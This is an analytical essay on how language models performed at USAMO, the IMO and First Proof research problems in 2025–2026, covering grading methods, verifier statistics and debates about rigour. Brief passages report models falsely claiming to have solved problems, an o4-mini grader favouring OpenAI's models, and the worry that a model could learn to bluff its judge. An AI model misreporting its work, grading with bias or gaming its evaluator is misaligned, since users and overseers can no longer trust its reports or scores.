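A larger version of this windmill pattern needs only 2,112 tiles on the full grid. To earn full marks, a contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer. One approach is to go through the columns from left to right and record the height of the uncovered square in each. Let $a$ be the largest number of columns one can pick so that the heights always rise, and $b$ the largest number so that they always fall. The hard part is to prove that a grid of side $n$ needs at least

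$$n+a+b-3$$

tiles. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres then gives $ab\ge n$. For $n=2025=45^2$ this means that $a+b$ is at least 90, so the number of tiles is at least $2025+90-3=2112$.

Epoch AI infers that no language model even found the number 2,112, because none got the point that *MathArena*'s marking scheme gives for a construction that reaches it. An OpenAI researcher said the company's model at least recognised that it did not have the right answer. Most humans also failed, but Dawn (2025) reports that five students had perfect scores, so at least five solved the problem.

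Chen has given only two other IMO problems since 2000 a rating of 50. The other five problems in 2025 were unusually easy as a group, with none rated above 25. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had used Lean to solve a problem rated 40. Epoch AI therefore argues that the two scores of 35 showed greater reliability but no new ability, since the exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50 that could have tested for it. Epoch AI also tried the public version of Deep Think on two hard problems from IMO 2024 whose answers were easy to check. The model failed both in all ten attempts.

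### USAMO 2026

A year after the first test, GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% of the points on a new USAMO exam, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. A jury of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed all the solutions. The review left GPT-5.4's total unchanged and added about one point each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, out of a maximum of 168 for four attempts at the exam.

| Model | Share of points, USAMO 2026 |
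|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% |

GPT-5.4's share corresponds to 160 of the 168 points. An incomplete proof loses between 1 and 7 points, so the 8 missing points came from two to eight of its 24 proofs, and the other 16 to 22 earned full marks. Even if it lost all 8 points on one problem, it averaged 5 out of 7 there. At USAMO 2025, by contrast, no model averaged more than 0.6 on any of the four harder problems. GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points, so 21 to 23 of its proofs were complete.

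GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in April 2026, after the contest, so they too could have been trained on the solutions, though their developers would have had very little time to use them. The 2026 contest may also have been easier than 2025's. Neither possibility is likely to explain much of the rise from under 5% to over 95%. Even Step 3.5 Flash, the weakest model in the table, scored higher than the 30% that the May version of DeepSeek-R1 earned the year before.

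### IMO 2026

Contestants sat the 2026 IMO papers on 15 and 16 July. Anthropic gave the papers to Claude Opus 5, whose training data ends in May 2026, and reported a score of 42 out of 42, based on four attempts at each problem without tools.

A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked it against published solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then judged every proof independently. A proof passed only if all three accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points.

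The other 18 proofs have only the panel's approval. Two of the panel's three members are Anthropic's own models, and two gave scores that were too high when each graded USAMO 2026 alone. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1% and that Opus 4.6 gave itself 58.9%, while the final score after human review was 47.0%. Requiring all three judges to agree makes such mistakes less likely, and the human experts confirmed every verdict they checked. But if the panel had missed a gap in four of the 24 proofs, each on a different problem, and the experts' proofs were chosen effectively at random, there was a $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, chance that the experts saw none of the four. The evidence that Opus 5 can solve all six problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so every time.

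Official graders marked some of the other entries, including that of NVIDIA's Nemotron system, which scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov and colleagues report that the system had selected its four complete proofs within 76 minutes and its other two submissions within 100 minutes. It kept searching until the four-and-a-half-hour deadline but found nothing it rated higher.

The team then let the search continue. After almost eight and a half hours in total, it produced a better proof of Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points. They did not have the official marking scheme, so this mark is unofficial. The result on Problem 3 did not improve.

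Other groups arranged their own marking. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models in several harnesses, the programs that run a model and manage its work. A proof got 7 points if it was complete and 0 if it left any essential step unproved. A model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both its developer's coding agent and AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

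Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) compared eight models, including several with downloadable weights. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs but were not told which model had written each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Each model made several attempts, and Cline counted the best score on each problem. The table lists the main results from all four sources.

| System | Points | Who marked the proofs | What the score counts |
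|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | three models; human experts for six of the 24 proofs | four single attempts per problem |
| Claude Fable 5 (*AutoFyn Technical Report*) | 42 | another model; three medallists reviewed the audits | agent runs |
| GLM 5.2 in AutoFyn (*AutoFyn Technical Report*) | 32.0 | another model; three medallists reviewed the audits | average over agent runs |
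| Nemotron system (Moshkov and colleagues) | 30 | official IMO graders | one submission per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Cline) | 42 | two or three models | best attempt on each problem |
| Claude Fable 5 (Cline) | 41 | two or three models | best attempt on each problem |
| Kimi K3 (Cline) | 35 | two or three models | best attempt on each problem |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Cline) | 30 | two or three models | best attempt on each problem |
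| GLM 5.2 (Cline) | 21 | two or three models | best attempt on each problem |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (Cline) | 16 | two or three models | best attempt on each problem |

DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Nemotron system both scored 30 points, but Nemotron's came from four complete proofs and two single points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5. Its other 9 points were partial credit, with 4 on Problem 2, 3 on Problem 3 and 2 on Problem 6. DeepSeek V4 Flash would score 21 under the standard in *AutoFyn Technical Report*. A contestant can't combine the best parts of several attempts, as Cline did. The 12 cents in the title excludes the cost of the attempts that did not count.

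DeepSeek V4 Flash's claim to a gold medal depends on especially doubtful points. It got 5 points on Problems 3 and 6, the two problems on which model graders had given Nemotron too many points. If official graders took away two of those 5 points, it would fall below the gold threshold of 29.

Most of the weaker systems failed on Problem 3, on which the median student scored 0. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, the models below the frontier did not solve it in any of their 18 runs in the two agent harnesses. In Cline's test, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 got full marks on it, while Claude Fable 5 lost one point and the other five models scored 3 or less.

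## Why one attempt by one model can almost never succeed

At USAMO 2025, the seven weakest models produced one complete proof in 168 attempts. Sixteen months later, Claude Opus 5 solved every problem at IMO 2026 with one attempt at each. A single attempt can therefore succeed, but almost never does when the problem is near the limit of what the model can solve.

### Every step has to hold

Suppose a proof has 40 steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof is right is $p^{40}$.

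| Chance that a step is right | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would look competent to anyone reading a single paragraph, but it would almost never complete a proof. At 99%, it would complete two proofs out of three. This helps explain how scores could rise so fast between 2025 and 2026. To go from completing 5% of proofs to completing 90%, a model has to reduce its error rate per step from about 7% to about 0.3%.

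The number 40 is arbitrary, because we could divide the same argument into more or fewer steps. Petrov and colleagues' results also don't give a value for $p$, because their judges recorded the first error in each failed attempt, not the share of steps that were correct.

Multiplying the probabilities also requires the errors to be independent, and real errors are not. If a model lacks the key idea, it gets many steps wrong together. Suppose it finds the idea in 5% of attempts and then gets all 40 steps right, while in the other 95% it gets 36 right and four wrong. On average 90.5% of its steps are right, so the formula predicts a success rate of 1.8%, but the true rate is 5%. Making the model more careful with routine algebra would not raise this rate, because every failure comes from the missing idea.

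The marks from USAMO 2025 look more like the result of missing ideas than of random slips. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 solved Problem 1 in all four attempts but got no points in 12 attempts at Problems 2, 3 and 5. If it had been making occasional slips in otherwise sound proofs, some of those 12 attempts would probably have gone wrong late enough to earn partial credit.

Independence also fails when a model repairs its mistakes. If it gets 10% of steps wrong at first but then fixes nine out of ten of these errors, 99% of the steps in the final text are right, and the chance of a complete proof rises from 1.5% to 67%. The model can make these repairs during its own reasoning or in a separate round of checking.

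### Finding the correct attempt

Another way to improve the odds is to try many times. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 32 independent attempts have an 81% chance of including a correct proof. On average, though, only 1.6 of the 32 proofs are correct, and some method is needed to identify a correct one. On problems with a final answer, a program can take the most common answer, but this fails when correct solutions are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each problem in a set of this kind and found many problems where the model reached the right answer, but only rarely. Voting is even less useful for proofs, because two correct proofs may have almost nothing in common.

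The usual alternative is a checker. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, which would be quite good by the standards of 2025. Out of 1,000 proofs by the same model, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted proofs are correct. In general, if the model succeeds with probability $s$ and the checker accepts correct proofs with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

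$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If a system keeps writing proofs until the checker accepts one, the checker will accept a proof within 32 attempts 99% of the time, but the proof the system submits will still be correct only about 32% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the chance that at least one attempt is correct minus the success rate after selection. In this example the gap is 49 percentage points.

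The next table uses the same checker with models of different ability. The last column is for a proof that passes two checks with independent errors.

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one correct in 32 | Accepted proofs that are correct, one check | The same, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 81% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | over 99% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | over 99% | 90% | 99% |

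A checker that works well for a strong model can thus be nearly useless for a weak one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship from Bayes' theorem. A weak model's wrong answers may also be more likely to pass the checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on programming tasks, using each task's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs worked. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

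Stroebl and colleagues also found that extra attempts can make results worse. When they counted wrong programs as harmful to the user, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. Easy tasks get solved early, so those still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard, and on these a false pass is more likely than a real success. They tested models from 2024 on coding tasks, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong work. Lean is the main exception, because if the formal statement is correct, the system can keep trying until a proof passes.

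For other checkers, repeating the check works well if the errors are independent. Requiring a proof to pass five checks would then let through only one wrong proof in 100,000, while still accepting 59% of the correct ones. But suppose that 2% of wrong proofs contain an error the checker can never detect. Of the 1,000 proofs, 19 wrong ones then pass every check, and about 30 correct ones remain after five checks. Only 61% of the accepted proofs are correct, and further checks lower this share because they remove only correct proofs. Even the 64 checks that DeepSeekMath-V2 used cannot catch errors of this kind.

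A model seems especially likely to miss errors in a proof it has just written. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes Ansatz, a system in which several copies of a model build up a shared store of intermediate results. In one experiment, the copies reviewed their own results using the verifier's prompts and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier later reread 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, and the fresh verifier may have been wrong about some of the 20. Even so, a rejection rate below 0.4% suggests that self-review was little better than no review.

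Selecting among several attempts helps only if at least one is a correct proof. At USAMO 2025, models often repeated the same wrong strategy, and in those cases there was no correct proof to select. Suppose a model averages 5% because it solves one problem in ten half of the time and never solves the other nine. With 32 independent attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve that one problem, so its success rate rises to 10%. Applying the 5% average to every problem would wrongly predict 81%.

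### What a few attempts can establish

Testers usually take only a few attempts per problem, which makes a score of zero hard to interpret. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all four attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 53%. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of failing four times in a row, so four failures don't show that it can't solve the problem. The original DeepSeek-R1 had no successes in 24 attempts at USAMO 2025, which puts the limit on its average success rate across the six problems at 12%. Grok 3 had one success in 24, and its limit is 18%. These results don't show which of the two models was better at completing proofs.

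The evidence is much stronger for the whole group than for any one model. None of the 176 attempts at the four harder problems succeeded, which puts an upper limit of 1.7% on the average success rate across the eleven models and those problems. Each model made only 16 of those attempts, so the upper limit for any one model is 17%. Showing that a single model succeeds less than 1% of the time would take about 300 attempts without a success, more than the 264 proofs that Petrov and colleagues' judges marked across all the models.

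Perfect scores have the same weakness. Even if all 24 of Claude Opus 5's proofs at IMO 2026 were complete, its true average success rate on those problems could be as low as 88%.

### Huang and Yang's loop

If these mechanisms explain the low scores, a system that repairs errors and selects among drafts should do much better than the model inside it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, built such a system from a model that had done poorly on the same contest. It works in six steps:

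1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer, and asks for proven partial results if the model can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The model, now instructed to act as a verifier, checks the solution step by step and lists the problems it finds.
4. The model reviews this list, to remove complaints that are mistaken.
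5. The model corrects the solution, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the check five times. It rejects one whose serious problems persist.

The second step addresses a limit on the length of the model's reasoning, which is separate from its mathematical ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per call, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on the first draft. Even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens to prove, so some single attempts failed because the model ran out of tokens. A second call gave it another 32,768, and the drafts became noticeably better.

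The verifier sorts flaws in a proof into two kinds. A critical error is a false inference or a factual mistake, such as a miscalculation. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as another case. After a gap, it provisionally accepts the conclusion and continues, but the prompt forbids it to fill the gap itself. One pass can therefore produce a long list of flaws to fix, whereas a grader who stopped at the first error would find only one.

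The verifier can also raise false alarms, such as flagging a nearly trivial statement as a gap. If the model rejects a complaint, it can rewrite the passage to prevent the misreading.

Correcting drafts is more efficient than discarding them, because the model keeps whatever was already right. On Problem 2, the geometry problem, the first draft was almost correct, with some small miscalculations that the verifier caught. For Problem 3, Huang and Yang generated 20 initial drafts, and the process produced a rigorous solution. A draft only had to overlap substantially with a correct proof, because the loop could fix the remaining errors.

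### The dispute over hints

Huang and Yang reported solutions to five of the six problems in July 2025, but they gave the model hints on two of them. They added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction" after the statement of Problem 1 and suggested analytic geometry for Problem 2. They disclosed the hints and argued that both methods are so general that a larger system would have assigned a copy of the model to try each one. In their view, the hints mainly saved computing time.

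The objection is that choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, and that Huang and Yang suggested methods that work. A system that tried ten methods would have to spend computation on nine that might fail. It would also have to recognise the correct proof among the ten results, and the verifier could accept a wrong proof from any of the other nine.

Huang and Yang later removed the two hints, changed nothing else, and solved both problems using more compute. This shows that the system did not need the hints, but not how often it succeeds without them, since a success would appear as one published proof whether it took one run or many. They then repeated the experiment with Grok 4 and GPT-5 in place of Gemini, again without hints, and reported solving the same five problems.

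All three versions failed on Problem 6, the tiling problem. Gemini answered 4,048, the number of tiles in the obvious diagonal arrangement. Its attempted proof that no arrangement uses fewer relied on the false claim that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The central tile of the 4 by 4 windmill pattern is a counterexample, because it lies to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right in the next. A verifier might catch the error, but the model would still need the windmill idea, and correcting a proof of the wrong answer is unlikely to lead to it.

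### How much the loop added

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 31.6% (best of 32 drafts) | 85.7% |
| IMC 2025, a contest for university students | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced set | 17.6% | 24.8% |

The IMO comparison is the least reliable of the three. *MathArena*'s judges graded the single model's proofs, while Huang and Yang offer their system's published proofs as evidence. Huang and Yang also reported that their system had found solutions, not its average score over a fixed number of runs.

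The International Mathematics Competition (IMC) gives better evidence, because *MathArena* ran the loop independently, using code that Huang and Yang had released before the contest. The loop's score would have placed it third among 434 participants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have come 92nd.

The gain was small on the advanced IMO-ProofBench. Luong and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of the loop in parallel on each problem. Each copy stopped after 30 rounds of checking and correcting, or after ten failed checks in a row. The system stopped working on a problem as soon as any copy returned a solution. It returned solutions for 28 of the 30 problems, and each solution had passed five checks.

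Yet the system earned only 52 of 210 points (24.8%). At most seven of the 28 proofs can have earned full marks, so at least 21 were false acceptances. Minor slips cannot account for this, since at most eight proofs can have earned even 6 points. Huang and Yang had written, from experience rather than measurement, that their verifier seldom missed critical errors. That seems to have been wrong on problems this hard.

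Running 100 copies may have made matters worse. Suppose a copy working on a problem it cannot solve has a 1% chance of producing a wrong proof that passes all five checks. The chance that at least one of 100 independent copies does so is 63%. Because the process stops at the first accepted solution, it would then return a wrong proof.

The gain was also uneven: 13 of the 15 extra points came from the 12 problems based on IMO 2024 and USAMO 2025, and only two from the 18 new problems. With one proof per problem, the difference could partly be luck, but it fits the calculation for weak models. The loop worked well on the IMC, where Gemini 2.5 Pro alone already earned more than half of the points, but helped little where the model was rarely close to a solution.

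### First Proof's third batch

By October 2026, single attempts could solve many problems well beyond olympiad level. First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems for which mathematicians had unpublished solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. Thirty experts reviewed the anonymised results.

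The reviewers scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1. A blank submission or an admitted partial result got 0, so a wrong proof scored lower than none. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. The table counts a problem as solved if the average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allows for small, easily corrected errors. The models are those listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

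| System | Models it used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra made one call per problem and cost $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a multi-call system from an academic team, cost $1,888 and solved two more problems. The additional $1,852 comes to $926 for each extra problem, compared with about $5 for each problem Astra solved. ProofCouncil cited earlier work adequately in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four for Astra.

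*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against attributing the two extra problems to checking and selection, because the systems differed in their models and tools as well as their organisation. ProofCouncil could use Astra Pro and models from two other companies. First Proof also did not test Astra with an equal budget. For $1,888, Astra could have attempted the whole set about 52 times, though it would then have needed a way to choose among the proofs.

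Ten problems are also too few to measure a difference of this size. Even if ProofCouncil solved all seven problems that Astra solved and two more, it would have a one-in-four chance of winning both of the problems on which they differed if the two systems were equally good. The previous batch offers a little more support. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system solved six of ten problems up to minor revisions, while OpenAI's entry solved five. But First Proof changed its scoring between the batches, so the results cannot simply be added.

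A multi-call system can do worse than the model it contains. MerLean had access to Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Siege scored low for a different reason. It abstained on five problems and solved three of the other five.

Ansatz's developers later ran their system on the same ten problems, with Astra as the model and no web access, and reported nine solved. The system solved eight within the original time limit and the ninth after the developers removed the limit. This is weaker evidence than the official results because a language model graded the solutions by comparing their final statements with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs.

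Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Kimi K3's best attempts had earned 35 points on the IMO 2026 problems in Cline's test, but on research problems it apparently did about as badly as the weakest models at USAMO 2025.

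## What near-zero scores show about reasoning

Kimi K3 earned 35 points on the IMO 2026 problems in Cline's test and all 42 in an investor's test reported by InternetUA, but the system built on it solved none of First Proof's research problems. It would be easy to conclude that the model cannot reason rigorously about research mathematics. In 2025, the USAMO scores invited a similar conclusion about olympiad problems and language models in general. Written out in full, the argument is:

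1. The marks were accurate.
2. The problems are a fair sample of rigorous reasoning.
3. A model that fails them lacks the ability. A bad prompt, too little computation or training aimed at final answers does not explain the failure.
4. The lack belongs to language models as a method, and not only to the models of early 2025.
5. Therefore, language models cannot reason rigorously at olympiad level.

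Petrov and colleagues wrote of "substantial limitations" in the ability of current models to generate rigorous proofs. They came closest to blaming the training method when they said that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, "may currently be insufficient" for tasks that need logical precision.

On the Lean community's chat forum in April 2025, Floris van Doorn said the results in Petrov and colleagues' paper supported the view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London agreed, and pointed out that Google DeepMind's success at IMO 2024 had relied on Lean. Van Doorn was unsure how strong the argument was, because new techniques might get much better results out of language models.

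### Whether the marks were right

The low marks are well supported. For six of the seven weakest models, the judges did not know which model had written a proof. They were also willing to give full marks, as they did for all four of the May DeepSeek-R1's solutions to Problem 1. Only one of 168 attempts was a complete proof, so small disagreements about partial credit could not make the success rate respectable.

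One automated grader, o4-mini, gave two models much higher marks than the human judges did. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded o1-pro 12.8 points and o3-mini 11.1, while the judges awarded them 1.2 and 0.9. O4-mini's marks would have put both models close to the best in the test. But o4-mini favoured OpenAI's models, which include these two. The judges also published their reasons, so anyone who suspects that they were too harsh can check.

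### What the problems measure

Oliver Nash, another participant in the forum discussion, argued that USAMO problems are so hard that scores on them provide little information. Many capable mathematicians who had never trained for olympiads would also do very badly. This is a good objection to reading much into low scores on Problem 6, on which 168 of the 188 students who handed in a paper got 0.

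That explanation works less well for Problems 1 and 4. Students earned full marks on 59% of the papers they handed in for those two problems, while the seven weakest models produced one complete proof in 56 attempts. The students had trained for contests, but the models had presumably seen many olympiad solutions too.

A more serious difficulty is that an olympiad problem tests several abilities at once. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* said that the harder problems require abstraction to derive general truths, creativity to come up with something new, and depth to carry out a solution with many steps, in addition to rigour and background knowledge. A model that never has the key idea gets 0 even if it could have written the rest of the proof perfectly.

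A rigorous solver who lacked the key idea for a proof would say so, or at least stop, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Their logical errors and false claims of success are therefore better evidence of poor rigour than their near-zero scores, which a missing idea could also explain.

In the same forum discussion, Jireh Loreaux described asking every model to prove something easier, a standard theorem about metric spaces, which are sets with a notion of distance. The theorem is that if every sequence in such a space has a subsequence converging to a point of the space, then any collection of open sets that covers the space includes finitely many that cover it. No model had succeeded, although the proof is in many textbooks.

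Kim Morrison tried it too. Claude 3.7 relied on the claim that each point of a metric space lies in only finitely many open sets. This is false even on the number line, where 0 lies in every open interval from $-1/n$ to $1/n$. Gemini 2.5 deduced the theorem from another result, but when Morrison asked it to prove that result, it used the original theorem.

Andy Jiang replied that this might be a failure of memory, since a model answering such a question is more like a person trying to recall a proof than one searching a library. Loreaux argued that a model able to reason should detect when a half-remembered proof doesn't work. That seems right, and it means that the weakness in 2025 extended to problems that don't need ingenuity. It did not last long. On 17 April, about two weeks after Loreaux's complaint, another participant reported a correct proof from the newly released o4-mini.

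### Missing ability or unfavourable conditions

Even among humans, a near-zero score can result from the conditions of the test. The average mark on Problem 3 at IMO 2017 was 0.042 out of 7. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, attributes this to Problem 2, which looked easy but took up so much time that few contestants seriously attempted Problem 3. Many students have solved Problem 3 when Chen gave it to them on its own.

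Epoch AI takes its difficulty ratings from the scale in the title, which runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. A problem rated 0 is too easy for the IMO, while those rated 55 or 60 are unsuitable for any timed exam. The ratings assume a well-trained student and count tedious details as well as ideas, so a problem that needs a long routine calculation can get a high rating. Chen stresses that the ratings are personal opinions and calls them "a whole lot of nonsense" at the end of the explanation.

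| Rating | Chen's label | Example | AI results by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | very easy | IMO 2025 Problem 1 | Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems solved it |
| 25 | medium | IMO 2025 Problem 3 | the same two systems solved it |
| 30 | medium-hard | USAMO 2025 Problem 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think solved it |
| 35 | tough | IMO 2024 Problem 5 | AlphaProof and the public models failed |
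| 40 | hard | IMO 2024 Problem 6 | AlphaProof solved it in Lean |
| 50 | brutal | IMO 2025 Problem 6 | the gold-medal systems failed |

Epoch AI's argument that models are not missing an ability rests mainly on the problem rated 30. In March 2025, when no model did well on this problem, Epoch AI's analyst wrote that o3-mini already seemed to have much of the "raw material" for it and several other USAMO problems, and that minor improvements would probably be enough to solve them. In May, Google announced that Deep Think had solved the problem rated 30.

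The blog post *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, written before Google's announcement, shows more precisely what was missing. In the problem, every degree-$k$ divisor of the polynomial $P$ has a zero coefficient. The usual proof assumes that all $n$ roots of $P$ are real and reduces the problem to the case $n=k+1$. If $Q$ is the polynomial whose roots are exactly some chosen $k+1$ of the roots of $P$, then every divisor of $Q$ also divides $P$, so every degree-$k$ divisor of $Q$ has a zero coefficient. $Q$ therefore satisfies all the conditions of the problem, and it is enough to find a contradiction for $Q$.

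This step is short and quite standard, but none of the models that *MathArena* tested found it. The blogger sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini dozens more times without success. The blogger then asked the models to list as many observations about the problem as they could, without having to solve it, and they listed many but never this one. Yet when asked whether the reduction made sense, o4-mini correctly explained why it did. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, on the same blog, reports a similar result for a medium-difficulty problem from IMO 2024, which o4-mini could solve, at least informally, when given the key trick as a hint.

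So these models could follow and justify a step that they could not find. The step may be harder to think of than it looks, because its usefulness becomes clear only later in the proof. The blogger also suggests that developers had trained the models on problems with short answers, where such reductions seldom come up.

An olympiad tests the ability to find the step, so it is fair to give the models a low mark for missing it. But the low mark doesn't support a general conclusion about rigour, since the models could justify the step when somebody supplied it.

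Epoch AI's argument is also incomplete, because Deep Think's success does not prove that o3-mini was only a minor improvement away. Deep Think was a newer system from a different company and used more computation. The ratings can't prove it either, because they measure difficulty for humans, and the public models' results at IMO 2025 did not follow them.

Epoch AI's own forecast shows how easily such judgements go wrong. Before IMO 2025, it gave a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution to any problem. Two systems then solved Problem 3, but it was unusually easy for a Problem 3. It concerns functions for which $f(a)$ always divides $b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}$, and it can be solved with obvious substitutions. For example, setting $a=b=n$ shows that $f(n)$ divides $n^n$. Epoch AI saw no sign of creativity in the solutions.

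Bad prompting doesn't convincingly explain the USAMO scores, since the prompt asked for every step of the proof. Petrov and colleagues also used the highest reasoning setting for OpenAI's four models and let six of the others reason for up to 64,000 tokens.

Huang and Yang later showed with their loop that more computation would have helped on some problems, but repeated attempts didn't help on others. Epoch AI's analyst ran o4-mini 100 times on IMO 2024 Problem 5, the snail problem, and it failed every time, which puts its success rate on that problem below 3% with 95% confidence. The model probably lacked a necessary idea, and a checker can't select an idea that none of the drafts contain.

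### Whether the limit belonged to the method

Claude Opus 5 earned full marks at IMO 2026, sixteen months after language models scored near zero at USAMO 2025. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. The claim that "the method" cannot work at olympiad level is therefore false if "the method" means using a language model to write proofs.

Van Doorn and Buzzard's view is still tenable in a weaker form. Opus 5 did not use a trusted verifier during the test, but a developer can use one during training, for instance by rewarding only proofs that Lean accepts. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on data from AlphaProof. DeepSeekMath-V2 is evidence that training doesn't require a trusted verifier, since its verifiers were language models and it still solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems.

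Training only on final answers may well have held models back in writing proofs, as had been claimed. DeepSeek's team kept GRPO, the algorithm that Petrov and colleagues mentioned, but changed the reward to give points for sound proofs and honest self-assessment. This suggests that the reward was a bigger obstacle than the algorithm. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* had raised doubts about whether such rewards would work, because a model might learn to bluff the model that judges it. DeepSeek partly guarded against this by using a second model to check the judging model's criticisms.

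Companies have said less about their other systems, and what they have said points to several causes. OpenAI's 2025 gold-medal model came from a team of three researchers. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, they describe about two months of work and an increase in thinking time from seconds to hours. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, they planned to train a model to think on its own for hours so that it could write proofs. The training and the longer thinking time were therefore introduced together. In a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Alexander Wei, one of the three, denied that the result came from a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

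Google DeepMind also combined several changes. According to its announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it used reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, more thinking time, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Any of these could have helped, but the announcement does not give their individual contributions.

The size of the models is harder to assess. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, one of the systems with full marks in 2026, is the lightest of three models in its family. The company evidently did not need its largest model, but even the lightest may be much larger than the models of early 2025.

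To separate the causes, a developer would have to vary one at a time, for example by training two models of the same size, one on answers and the other on proofs, and giving both the same thinking time. None of these accounts includes such an experiment. Better reliability may be enough to explain the rise. Epoch AI attributed the remaining failures of public models on moderately hard problems in 2025 to unreliability, and a modest fall in the error rate per step can greatly increase the number of complete proofs.

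### A model, a procedure or an approach

A low score can support a claim about a particular model, a way of using it, or language models in general. In 2025, the evidence was much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about particular models was well supported. In spring 2025, o3-mini's first proof of a new USAMO problem was likely to be wrong. With only 24 attempts per model, the exact success rates were uncertain, but the weakest seven models were clearly unreliable.

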